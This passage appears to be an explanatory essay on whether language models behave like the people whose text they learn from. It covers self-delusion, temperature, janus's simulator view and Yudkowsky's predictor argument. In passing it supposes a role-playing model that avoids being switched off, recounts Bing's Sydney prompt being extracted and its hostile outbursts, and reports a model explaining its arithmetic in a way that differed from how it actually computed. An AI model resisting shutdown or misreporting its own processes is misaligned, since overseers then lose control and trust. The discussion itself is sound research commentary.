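This does not contradict the forum example, in which a 60% share for "Canberra" would accompany an answer that is always right. Quiz questions usually appear in text with their correct answers, so predicting the text mostly means predicting the correct answer, but on a forum full of mistaken people it also means predicting wrong answers.

### The model's own output as evidence

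When a model generates text, it treats the tokens it has just produced as the same evidence they would be if someone else had written them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting mistakes self-delusions and explains them with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that list which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew where the prize was.

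The model makes a good spectator. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. But suppose the model has to choose. It picks box 1 at random, reads its own choice as the latest entry in the record and predicts a prize with certainty, because everyone who opened box 1 in the training records knew that the prize was there. The correct probability is still one half:

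P(prize in box 1 | the expert chose box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | the model chose box 1 at random) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the model's own outputs as interventions, a term from the theory of causation. An intervention can be evidence about its effects but not about the hidden facts that would normally have caused it. The model should learn nothing from having chosen box 1, though it may learn from finding a frog there. People seem to make a similar distinction when they move. The brain sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system, and researchers have suggested that this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

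The same thing can happen in writing. A model that has sampled 3 July as a stranger's birthday may add that her star sign is Cancer, as confidently as if it had looked up the date. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it has tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question.

The chain rule still applies when a perfect predictor writes alone, so the birthdays it invents match the star signs it invents, as they do in human text. This guarantee fails when something outside the model supplies part of the text. In the box game, half of the model's games end with a frog, but none of the expert's recorded games do. A chatbot is in a similar position whenever a user replies or a program returns the result of a command.

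The box game shows that the problem can arise, but not how often it occurs in real models. Ortega and colleagues note that the harm is smaller where the context already reveals the hidden fact, since the model then has nothing to infer from its own choice. A model could also learn that a guess is weak evidence from the many people who say in writing that they are guessing. Further training can help too. Ortega and colleagues show that suitable error signals can teach a model to treat its own actions as interventions, and reward-based training exposes it to the results of its own outputs.

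### Prompts unlike the corpus

After a model finds a frog, its prompt contains a kind of record that never appears in its training text. The loss is an average over text that does appear there, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes after such a record. Two models can therefore both reach the lowest possible loss and continue the same unfamiliar prompt in opposite ways.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with an artificial language. Every string in it, such as "aabb", obeys two rules: it has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come before the b's. The prompt "abaa" breaks the order rule, so it never occurs in training, but a model can still obey the number rule by adding two b's. A Transformer trained on the language obeyed the number rule in 43.7% of its completions of such prompts, far more often than an untrained one. The researchers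 then trained two other models with additional examples, helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three trained models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings, but they differed widely in how often they obeyed the number rule on prompts that broke the order rule.

The loss could not have produced the 43.7%, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others. People also fall back on existing tendencies in unfamiliar situations. A network's tendencies may resemble theirs, but nothing in the loss requires this.

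Even if the internet contains nearly everything, so that few prompts have a probability of exactly zero, a very rare prompt has hardly any effect on the average loss. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They consider a theoretical kind of text for which a perfect predictor has this ability, and show that a model can have an arbitrarily small divergence from the perfect predictor and still lack the ability on sufficiently long prompts. Actual language models do learn from examples in prompts, and the proof implies that a low loss does not fully explain why they can. It does not imply that training would ever find a model that lacks the ability.

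*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) points out that theories of learning usually assume test data of the same kind as the training data, which is unrealistic when people use one model for many different tasks. Kalai and colleagues suggest that even a simple question like "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare enough in training text to make some models answer wrongly.

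### How the sampling rule changes behaviour

The chain-rule argument also requires the program to sample from the model's unaltered probabilities, and programs often don't. Many use a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and as T approaches 0, the chance that the program picks the most likely token approaches 1.

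At a temperature of 1, a program that samples from a perfect predictor of the forum where 60% of people answer "Canberra" is right 60% of the time, like the people it imitates. At 0.5 it is right 69% of the time, and at 0.1 it is right 98% of the time. If it always chooses the most likely answer, it is right every time and no longer reproduces the mistakes of the other 40%, although the model and everything it encodes have stayed the same.

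*Transcendence*, a chess study by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), proves that under certain assumptions, ordinary sampling from a model never beats the best player in its training data. The proof assumes that the games come from many players of different abilities, each equally likely to supply the move in any position. The model with the lowest loss then plays like the average of them all, and an average cannot score higher than its best member. Sampling at a low temperature can beat the best player because it works like a majority vote. If weak players usually find a reasonable move but blunder in different ways, the reasonable move gets the most votes.

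To test this, the researchers trained models of 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess. The models saw only the written moves and the results, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish to measure its strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1,000 and 1,300 played at a rating of around 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. The model limited to 1,500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

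For the model trained on players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The voting explanation predicts this uneven gain, because avoiding a blunder at a critical moment matters more than slightly improving many ordinary moves. A vote cannot remove a mistake that most players share, and the researchers suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 failed to improve because its players' moves were less varied. They found less variety in the positions that occurred often enough to compare.

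Zhang and colleagues claim only that a low temperature removes errors, not that it produces new ideas. They did not measure whether the stronger play resembled that of people rated 1,500. But the model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 clearly stopped playing like them, and lowering the temperature, a setting outside the model, was enough to cause this.

Majority voting makes answers less accurate when the majority is wrong. If 60% of the forum's users wrote "Sydney", a program that always chose the likeliest answer would never write "Canberra". Majority voting also cannot supply missing context, and Corielli proves that changing the temperature never can either. Raising it produces more errors where the answer is certain, and lowering it makes an unfounded prediction look firmer. Suppose 1 January is slightly more likely than the other dates after "My sister was born on".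 At a temperature near 0, the program would give every sister that birthday, so even taken together the dates would no longer look realistic.

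## The simulator view: the model and the characters it writes

Base models learn to predict text by millions of writers who contradict one another. A model that predicts all of them well can't share the opinions and abilities of any single one. In September 2022, a writer using the pseudonym janus built an account of language models on this observation in *Simulators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Its main idea is that the model is distinct from the character whose words it produces. Premise 2 of the inference, that whatever encodes human-level knowledge behaves in a human-like way, treats the two as the same.

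### A rule and the things that obey it

janus applies the word "simulator" to any model that learns by predicting one part of its data from another, whether the data are text, images or the states of a game. Such a model has what janus calls the simulation objective: its score depends only on how well its predictions match the probabilities in the training data. By the chain-rule argument, a program that samples from a model with a perfect score writes as the original sources do.

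The essay compares the model to a law of physics. The same laws apply to a falling rock and a person planning a holiday, but they don't have the person's goals. A language model is likewise a fixed rule for extending text, and the people who appear in the text develop under that rule. janus calls anything that develops this way a simulacrum. Most simulacra that matter here are characters, but a table of share prices that the model continues is also one.

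John Conway's Game of Life shows the distinction on a small scale. On a grid of cells that are either on or off, one short rule sets each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. Some starting patterns die out, some stay still, and one called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. The rule does not mention gliders, and someone who had seen only a glider would be wrong to conclude that the rule makes all patterns crawl. janus thinks people make this mistake when they judge a whole model by one of its outputs. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student and not to the laws of physics, which also governed the student who passed.

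The comparison between a language model and the laws of physics breaks down over where knowledge is stored, which matters for the inference. A student's knowledge is in the student's brain, which physics acts on, and the laws themselves contain no course material. A language model's facts are mostly in its parameters, so they are part of the rule, the counterpart of physical law. A five-word prompt can bring out a date that the prompt doesn't contain. janus recognises this difference and warns against applying to language models the conclusion that only the student, and never the law, has knowledge. A page of text also leaves out most of the situation it came from, so a model has to treat the page as evidence and fill in the rest, as human imagination does.

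On the simulator view, the simulator holds the encoded knowledge, while the behaviour is that of the character it writes. Premise 1 can therefore be true of a model even when the model writes as someone who knows very little.

### Any goal, and any ability up to a limit

janus states the general claim as the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to a limit set by the model's own power. The name comes from the older orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. janus adds the assumption that agents are in principle predictable. If agents of every combination are possible, and a model can predict agents, then one model can produce the words of a brilliant villain, a kind fool or both in the same scene.

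A character can be less capable than the model writing it, but not more capable than the model allows. A better predictor can still predict stupid behaviour, just as a strong chess player can often see which blunder a beginner is about to make. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus describes training a 2.7-billion-parameter model on written chess games. It played at a rating of about 1800 in short games, but in long ones it began making nonsensical moves, probably because it lost track of the board. If so, a prompt that introduced the player as a grandmaster would not have fixed the problem.

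The thesis is about what a predictor can do, and janus notes that it assumes training has produced a model that aims at prediction. It does not guarantee that a particular model can play every character below its limit. In the study by Li and colleagues, models told to answer as weak students still answered most of the hard questions easily. Those models were not pure predictors, so their failure doesn't refute the thesis, but it does show that a model can play an ignorant character only if it has learned which things such a person gets wrong.

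### The descriptions that janus rejects

Before language models worked well, researchers classified hypothetical AI systems by what they would be designed to do. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates three of these categories with global warming. An agent has the built-in goal of stopping it and acts without further instructions. A genie waits for an order, such as to write and send an angry letter to the coal industry. An oracle answers questions about what people should do. Researchers also spoke of tools, which do one specific task, as Google Maps does. With the right prompt, a base model can produce text that fits any of these descriptions, but janus objects that it isn't trained to be any of them.

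A base model will write both sides of a quarrel, or a villain's plan and then the villain's downfall. If it were an agent that wanted what its characters want, it would have to want opposite things at once. janus also rejects the view that the model is an agent whose single goal is to play roles accurately, because such an agent should also want things that help with role-playing. For example, it should steer towards text that is easy to predict and try to avoid being switched off. Next-token training gives no reason to expect either, because the model generates no text during that training and so is never rewarded for the effects its text would have.

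janus contrasts this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. One such network, which drew anime characters, always posed them with their hands hidden. Hands are hard to draw, and the network's training rewarded any picture that passed as real, so leaving them out paid off. A text generator trained in this way might steer conversations away from subjects that would expose it as a machine, and janus would be willing to call that an agent that wants to role-play well. A next-token model gains nothing by avoiding a difficult subject, since the training documents determine what it has to predict.

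The oracle description doesn't fit a base model because an oracle tries to tell the truth, while a base model is trained to predict text. It might continue a question with an answer, another question, or the rest of a story in which somebody asked it. If it does answer, the answer may be false because the likely writer would have got it wrong, which makes it a good prediction under the training objective. A model that could write only true sentences would be bad at predicting novels and social media posts. In janus's terms, training makes the base model realistic, so its answers are correct only where realistic text would be correct.

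A prompt that suggests a more accurate kind of document can therefore improve the answers. janus reported that GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists rose by 400% when the prompt imitated Python code. The model had not changed, but the new prompt resembled documents in which lists nearly always come out sorted. Calling a model a "tool" has a similar fault to calling it an "oracle", because the word describes what people use the model for and leaves out everything else it can write.

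Behaviour cloning, the last description, means training a system to reproduce a skill from recordings of someone who has it. janus accepts that language models are literally trained this way but thinks the phrase misleads in two ways. First, it suggests one demonstrator, whereas a model learns from a vast number and can continue prompts unlike anything they wrote, because words combine freely to describe new situations. Second, it suggests that a copy can't exceed the original. janus's counterexample is the Decision Transformer, which learned from random behaviour and could still produce high-scoring behaviour. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues support the same objection, because at low temperatures they outplayed everyone in their training data.

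### One question in a textbook and on a forum

Suppose a base model has encoded the reason winter is colder than summer. The Earth's axis is tilted, so for part of the year one hemisphere leans away from the Sun and gets weaker sunlight and shorter days. Many people believe instead that the Earth is farther from the Sun in winter. (It is in fact closest in early January, during the northern winter.)

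One prompt is a page from an astronomy textbook that ends with the exercise "Why is winter colder than summer?" and the word "Answer:". The other is a forum post that reads "my kid asked why winter is colder than summer lol, easy, its because". An ideal predictor takes each prompt as evidence about who is writing. If we simplify by allowing only informed and mistaken writers, then:

P(tilt) = P(informed) × P(tilt | informed) + P(mistaken) × P(tilt | mistaken)

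Let informed writers give the tilt as the reason 98% of the time and mistaken writers 5% of the time. The remaining numbers are also invented:

| Prompt | Chance that the writer is informed | Probability of the tilt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 99% | 97% |
| Forum post | 30% | 33% |

The same parameters give the right answer almost every time in the textbook and only a third of the time on the forum, though the model encodes the same information about the seasons in both cases. Even on the forum, the model needs the correct explanation, because somebody may reply "no, it's because of the", and the best prediction is then "tilt". It also needs the wrong explanation and its consequences. If another user asks the original poster when the Earth is farthest from the Sun, a realistic reply is "January", which is false but consistent with the poster's mistake.

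An astronomer could also make all these predictions, but she has her own answer, just as the linguist still says "ate". A program that samples from a base model uses the prediction itself as the answer.

The calculation describes an ideal predictor, and a real model may not compute anything like it. But there is some evidence that base models infer a lot about the writer. janus gave the base version of GPT-4 the text of a forum comment by the prolific blogger Gwern Branwen and asked it, in effect, to predict the author's name. It gave the right name a probability of about 92%. For a comment by Beth Barnes in the same discussion, it gave her name a probability of 6%. Another user pointed out that Gwern was an easy case because he had written more than 11,000 comments on the site. The same user had earlier tested GPT-3 on new tweets from accounts with over 10,000 followers and estimated that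 it named the author about 10% of the time, which is still far better than guessing.

This also explains why base models are awkward to control. In janus's experience, a user who wants a different continuation has to change the text itself, such as who is speaking or what kind of document it is, because the model treats the whole prompt as part of the document. janus found GPT-4's base model more sensitive to small changes in the prompt than an earlier base model, and harder to redirect by adding details that contradicted the rest of the prompt. A better predictor may therefore be less likely to write the wrong character when a prompt contains misleading details.

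### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed a similar account for chatbots in *Role play with large language models*, a paper that janus regards as restating the ideas of *Simulators*. They propose describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can apply words such as "believes" and "wants" to the character without making a claim about the network. A conversation usually fits many characters, so in their account the model has a distribution over characters rather than a single one, and the distribution narrows as the conversation goes on.

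They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The user asks the chatbot to think of an object and tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates this reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well.

Suppose the answers so far establish that the object is metal, belongs in a kitchen and gets hot, and the model now gives "kettle" a probability of 40%, "saucepan" 35% and "toaster" 25%. If we generate the reply three times, the probability that all three name the same object is 0.4³ + 0.35³ + 0.25³, or about 12%. The other 88% of the time, at least two replies will name different objects as the one the chatbot had been "thinking of".

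A person who chose a kettle at the start of the game remembers it throughout. If we could rewind to just before the reveal, an honest player would still remember the kettle and say "kettle" every time. The chatbot's reply depends only on the text so far, which names no object. The network computes internal states from that text, but they are the same each time, so if they had determined the choice of a kettle, every reply would be "kettle". A person could also play without choosing anything, give consistent answers and invent an object at the end, and that player might well name something else after a rewind.

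Nobody could detect the difference from a single game, because the chatbot, like an honest player, gives consistent answers and names an object that fits them. The difference appears only when someone gives the model the same input repeatedly and compares its replies. We can't run this test on people because they remember the last attempt.

The chatbot could give stable replies without having chosen an object. At a temperature near 0, the program would say "kettle" every time because it is the most likely word. Models that write out their reasoning before replying can do something closer to choosing. Such a model could write "kettle" in its reasoning before the first question. If the program keeps that reasoning in the text, the model can refer back to it in later replies, much as a person would use memory.

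### What the word "simulation" describes

A critical review of *Simulators* reads the essay as claiming that a model works by internally simulating the process that produced its training text. The review's counterexample is a hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. People sometimes post a hash followed by the text it came from. To predict that text, the model would have to reverse the hash. Simulating the writer's steps would not help, because the writer started with the text and computed the hash from it. The review also compares the model to an actor in a historical film, who plays the part partly by thinking about the period and about which scenes will be difficult, rather than by simulating the character's mind.

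Zack M. Davis replied that language models are indeed predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward in time. He suggested that janus might have chosen a better word, but he thought the essay captured the most surprising development in AI of the past few years. janus defends the word by saying that "Predictors are (with a sampling loop) simulators!" On this reading, the network makes a prediction to produce each token. The simulation is the growing text, and the network supplies the rule that takes it from one state to the next.

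This answers the objection about hashes, but it leaves a much weaker claim. By the same standard, almost any system that works in steps could count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself to win. One defender of the essay replied that the simulator description is still informative because part of what it implies about language models would be false of AlphaZero. If a user gives AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by the world champion Magnus Carlsen, it will look for the best next move, not the one Carlsen would play. A model that learned by predicting games would continue in his style, as far as it could recognise it.

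The weaker claim also gives a rule for predicting a base model's output, which is to work out what kind of writer most likely produced the text so far and what that writer would put next. The rule fails where the writer could do something that the model can't. If a document states a huge number and then lists its prime factors, the writer had the factors, but the model may have no way to find them. The rule is also hard to apply to knowledge that no single writer has. Base models could discuss blood donation and write rap lyrics, but it was reportedly difficult to get a well-reasoned rap about blood donation from them. Few people write such things, so the prompt had to suggest an unusual writer who would.

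The simulator view can also lead to circular explanations. Saying that a model gave a wrong answer because it was simulating someone who would give that answer explains nothing unless we can identify the character from the prompt before seeing the reply, as in the example of the textbook and the forum.

janus's own later assessment is modest. They say that *Simulators* mostly makes obvious and uncontroversial points, that readers who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it, and that it predicts nothing in conflict with the ordinary machine-learning account. If so, the essay can't support strong conclusions about what happens inside a network. In particular, it gives no reason to think that a model's abilities stop at the human level, or that larger models will only ever be more faithful copies of people, though some readers drew both conclusions. The argument against premise 2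 doesn't depend on either. It requires only that different prompts bring out different characters from the same parameters, which is a fact about outputs.

### Whether anything stands behind the characters

A human actor who plays a fool has opinions of their own, and we can ask for them after the show. We might naturally suppose that a model also has a real self behind its characters. A popular cartoon draws the model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiling mask. *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* uses this image to argue that we talk only to the mask and so can't know whether the shoggoth is in agony or ecstasy. The post presents this as a consequence of janus's framework, but a commenter objected that it does not follow.

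The commenter is right about the framework. In *Simulators*, janus treats a coherent role-player behind the roles as an extra hypothesis for which they had seen no evidence. Shanahan and colleagues likewise deny that a base model has a true voice that a clever prompt could uncover. A character in a story may have an author with intentions the character lacks, but the model infers that author from the text too. If a hostile review of the story follows, the author's intentions no longer direct the text.

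There may still be a hidden agent, despite the lack of evidence for one. Next-token prediction doesn't reward a model for having goals of its own, but a network might acquire some anyway. janus lists whether this happens, and how anyone could test for it, as open questions. All the characters do share the network's limits. A model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" will have that weakness whether it is writing a professor or a child. Someone who compares its professor with real professors may therefore find errors that come from the network rather than the role.

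### From base models to chatbots

janus wrote *Simulators* about models like GPT-3, before ChatGPT existed. Companies now give most users a model that has had further training to speak as one character. Anthropic's persona selection model, which credits janus and Shanahan among others, extends the simulator view to such systems. The character had little to build on at first. *the void* describes it as starting out highly underspecified, with some of the gaps later filled by whatever people said about language models.

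The view can still explain some behaviour of these chatbots. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on a hidden prompt that called it Sydney. Users who extracted the prompt found rules against discussing life, sentience or emotions and against disagreeing with the user. janus argued that a model would treat these instructions as evidence about Sydney's character, and infer someone who needed such restraints and probably resented them. Sydney did become notorious for hostile outbursts. The case is suggestive at best, since nobody compared Sydney with an otherwise identical chatbot that lacked the rules.

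Reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with the simulator view. When a company rewards a language model for solving mathematics problems, the training is more like AlphaZero's than like that of Maia, which learned to predict people's chess moves. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, so the model gets none for a mistake, even one a person might make.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but argues that it leaves out how a model searches for answers. In a simple form of written reasoning, the model produces an answer, writes "wait", produces a different answer, repeats this a few times and picks the best. The processes that avoid repetition and compare answers don't depend on any character, though the character can still affect which answers come up and which one the model picks. In the post's example, a robot wants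 to make coffee and a baby is in its way. If the robot runs on a friendly character, it either never considers kicking the baby aside or rejects the idea after considering the result. The post expects more reinforcement learning to make the search more efficient and to add biases of its own.

janus has also moved on to these systems, and by October 2025 their research dealt mainly with the personalities and welfare of chat models. In their assessment of *Simulators* they had already listed, as work still to be done, the question of how a simulator changes when developers train it by other methods. For a base model, the text in the prompt is the best guide to which character will answer. For a chatbot, the company has largely settled that before the user types anything, and whether its character resembles a person depends on what the company rewarded.

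## Predicting people compared with being a person

The simulator view concerns which character a base model writes. It leaves open how the network works out what that character will say next, and whether it does so in anything like the way a person would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks a close resemblance is unlikely. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, uses "GPT" for models trained by next-token prediction and argues roughly as follows:

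1. Some text is harder to predict than to write.
2. Predicting someone's errors is different from being prone to them.
3. So predicting human text is a different task from being a human, and a harder one.
4. So it would be surprising if a system trained on that task came to think as humans do.

The conclusion about process matters for premise 2 of the inference because people's knowledge is a good guide to their behaviour only when they share a process.

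### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky uses an example to argue that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. A web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the page picked two primes, such as 53 and 61, multiplied them and wrote "3233, 53, 61". A model that has seen only "3233" must factor it to know what comes next. That is easy with four digits, but if the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them, even though multiplying them is still quick. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to manage it either.

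Pages that give a hash before the text it came from have the same property, and they also show how a predictor's own writing could differ from a person's. When a person writes such a page, the hash matches the text. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that a model could in principle produce a match too, by choosing the text internally before writing the hash. But next-token training discourages this, because the model can't predict which text a real page will contain, and committing to one text's hash nearly always scores worse than giving every possible character the same probability. The commenter therefore expects a trained model to write a random string followed by an unrelated text, which would look normal to anyone who didn't compute the hash.

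Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. A scientist runs an experiment and then reports the result, but a model has to use the earlier parts of the paper to predict it. An essayist can spend a day on a paragraph, while a model gets a fixed number of computing steps for each token.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a person told to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." The speaker needs no particular skill, since any nonsense would do. A mind that has read the speaker's entire social media history might give "mongo" a probability of 20% after hearing the first three words, for a surprisal of 1.6 nats. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 possible nonsense words would have a surprisal of 9.2 nats. Any improvement between those two figures lowers the loss, even one far beyond what a human listener could achieve.

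Next-token training therefore keeps rewarding progress after a model reaches human ability. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post had heard skilled Google engineers say the opposite, that models must level off at human intelligence because people wrote the internet. Two of the post's main critics, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit, agree with Yudkowsky that this view is wrong.

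A model can get better at predicting what people write without getting better at what they were trying to do. Another commenter imagined a GPT trained on every human chess game. Predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves would take a brilliant understanding of chess, but the model would still learn to play human chess, and the chess engine Stockfish would easily beat it. A reply pointed out that text often gives an outcome before the events that led to it. If game records list the winner first, a user could begin a new record by stating that White wins, and a good enough predictor would then supply moves that fit. Superhuman prediction might be enough to produce superhuman chess, but only if the user prompts for something other than a typical human game.

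### Predicting a mistake and making it

To explain the second premise, Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes. She makes those mistakes when she plays you on stage, but this does not mean she is as error-prone as you are.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the comparison in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their version, the actress must learn to predict each drunk in a bar individually. Nobody would expect this to make her drunk, or expect her to feel drunk if she acted out one of her predictions. They also imagine someone constantly adjusting her brain to improve the predictions, as training adjusts a network. The adjustments would tend to keep her sober, because being drunk would make her thinking sloppy and she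 might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Likewise, a model whose own processing became disordered whenever it read about a drug trip might predict that an English speaker would continue in Chinese.

This is a good argument that the predictor as a whole won't take on the condition of the person it predicts. It doesn't rule out that one part of the network works much as the person does while other parts track who is speaking. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for something like this when they say that the actress might develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, and that a predictor can run a detailed simulation without turning into the thing it simulates.

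Sometimes the easiest way to predict a person's mistake is to copy the process that produces it. Kulveit divides errors into systematic and random ones. For example, a child might always subtract the smaller digit in each column from the larger, and so answer 45 to 52 − 17 and 63 to 83 − 26. A predictor that follows the same faulty rule will get the child's answer every time, and it is hard to imagine a method that takes less computation. Predicting random slips doesn't require a deep model of the child. If the child miscopies a digit one time in fifty, a predictor can't realistically tell which slip will come next, so the best it can do is assign a total probability of 2% to miscopied digits.

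Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting errors and being prone to them still holds despite this objection, because the same predictor can subtract correctly when it is predicting the teacher. But it predicts the child by using the child's own method, so the distinction is not a reason to expect the predictor's process to be inhuman.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a separate reason, based on how people predict each other. A person can work out what Alice will do if she gets angry by letting part of themselves be angry and noticing how they would behave. This works because Alice's brain has the same basic structure as theirs. A language model begins training with nothing like a human mind, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the most effective way for it to predict anger will not involve becoming angry first.

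The starting points do differ, but that does not determine where training ends. Models train on trillions of tokens, and much of what angry people write is similar. A network with limited capacity might learn one general model of how anger affects people and adjust it for each writer, which would give it a template of its own. That template might or might not work like human anger. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that claiming it does requires further argument, but so does their conclusion that what lies behind the model's words "isn't very human-like at all".

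### Whether the task is harder than being human

Kulveit mainly objects to the comparison of difficulty. Human brains also try to predict their sensory input. Perfectly predicting everything a person might see would require understanding everything that affects it. Kulveit gives the example of a friend who analysed data for the discovery of the Higgs boson, and whose brain had to model the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions. He argues that, with no limit on performance, predicting what the eye receives is as hard as predicting the internet.

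People and models both fall far short of that limit, and neither clearly ranks higher at the levels they do reach. In a later exchange under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit notes that people couldn't do GPT-4's task as well as GPT-4 does, and that GPT-4 would fail at the human task. A phone isn't a greater mind than a person just because it can store a 50,000-digit random number that no person could remember.

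Christiano makes a related point with an altered game of rock-paper-scissors. You see your opponent's move in advance, but only in a code nobody knows how to break in practice. Perfect play requires breaking the code, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a player who ignores the message and picks at random wins a third of the time. If a trained program wins a third of the time, we learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play. Similarly, Christiano thinks matching GPT-4's actual loss on GPT-4's task is probably much easier than matching human performance on the human task.

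Yudkowsky replied that he had meant a narrower claim, that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He was answering people who thought that a system trained on human text could never learn abilities that humans lack. A later defence posted under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* reads the post the same way. The claim is true on this reading, but another defender of the post points out that the same is true of practically all tasks, including playing chess and calculating the digits of pi.

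The narrower claim does little to support the final step. Human chess players also face a task that no human can do perfectly, and they think like humans while attempting it. One reviewer notes that the difficulty of the training task is irrelevant to showing that models think differently, and that the task has to be different from what humans do. The tasks clearly differ, since a person has to stay alive, work and get on with other people, and predicts text only incidentally, if at all. The remaining argument is that systems trained for such different purposes will probably solve their problems differently. This is a reasonable expectation before looking inside a network, but it is far from a proof.

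### What the training task reveals about the model

The same reviewer accuses the post of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim and then treating that defence as support for a bolder one. The modest claim is that GPTs are trained to predict. The bolder claim, made in the title and the last line, is that GPTs are predictors and not imitators.

The charge is largely fair, because a network may predict people by imitating how they think or by some other method that gives equally good predictions. Similarly, a pupil may pass history exams by memorising model answers or by understanding the period, and the marks don't show which. Some of this dispute also seems to be about terms, since janus defends the word "simulator" by arguing that a predictor run in a loop is one.

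Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that models are best thought of as predictors, and he expects them to think in ways very unlike humans. But he adds that the loss function doesn't determine whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. He proposes comparing how well a model forecasts the end of a news story when it predicts the ending directly and when it predicts the words of a person reasoning step by step about the ending. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as they do in people.

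Written reasoning has since become a standard way to get better answers, as in the factual recall experiments by Gekhman and colleagues and by Calderon and colleagues. This seems to support the view that models borrow human methods, but some of the gain can come from extra computation alone. Reinforcement learning has also shaped the reasoning of current models, and rewards for correct answers can favour steps that no person would write. Christiano's comparison would therefore have to use a base model to test what next-token prediction alone produces.

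Even if Yudkowsky is right that the process is entirely unlike ours, the output could still be human-like. His actress makes the same mistakes as the person she plays, as long as she predicts them correctly. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine that predicted tides by adding up the motions of a set of pulleys. It worked nothing like the sea, but its predictions were close on ordinary days. They could be far too low during a storm, because wind can raise the sea and the machine had no part that corresponded to wind. Similarly, a model with an inhuman process might match people on familiar kinds of text but differ from them on unusual prompts.

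Human-like mistakes are weak evidence of a human-like process. A tired person and a language model may both get the last question on a page wrong simply because it is the hardest. One commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* concludes that interpretability research (the study of networks' internal workings) and neuroscience should settle whether models and brains represent the same things.

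### How models do addition

Some of the clearest evidence about how language models reach their answers comes from simple sums. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59 by several routes at once, rather than by recalling a memorised answer or using the longhand method taught in school. One route estimated the total at roughly 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results point to 95.

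The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such guidance. This is very close to the difference Yudkowsky describes, because the model accurately predicted what a person would say about adding but added in some other way.

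The model also used the last-digit component in text that contained no sums. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it used the component to work out the year of publication. The researchers changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998 by replacing the component with the one for two numbers ending in 9.

Two other studies found methods that are even less like the schoolbook one. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The researchers propose that the models add by manipulating this helix with a "Clock" algorithm. The idea is similar to adding on a clock face, where moving the hour hand four places on from 9 brings it to 1. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1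 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. The model uses it, for example, to find the month six months after August. Goodfire suspects that people do not share the model's strategy.

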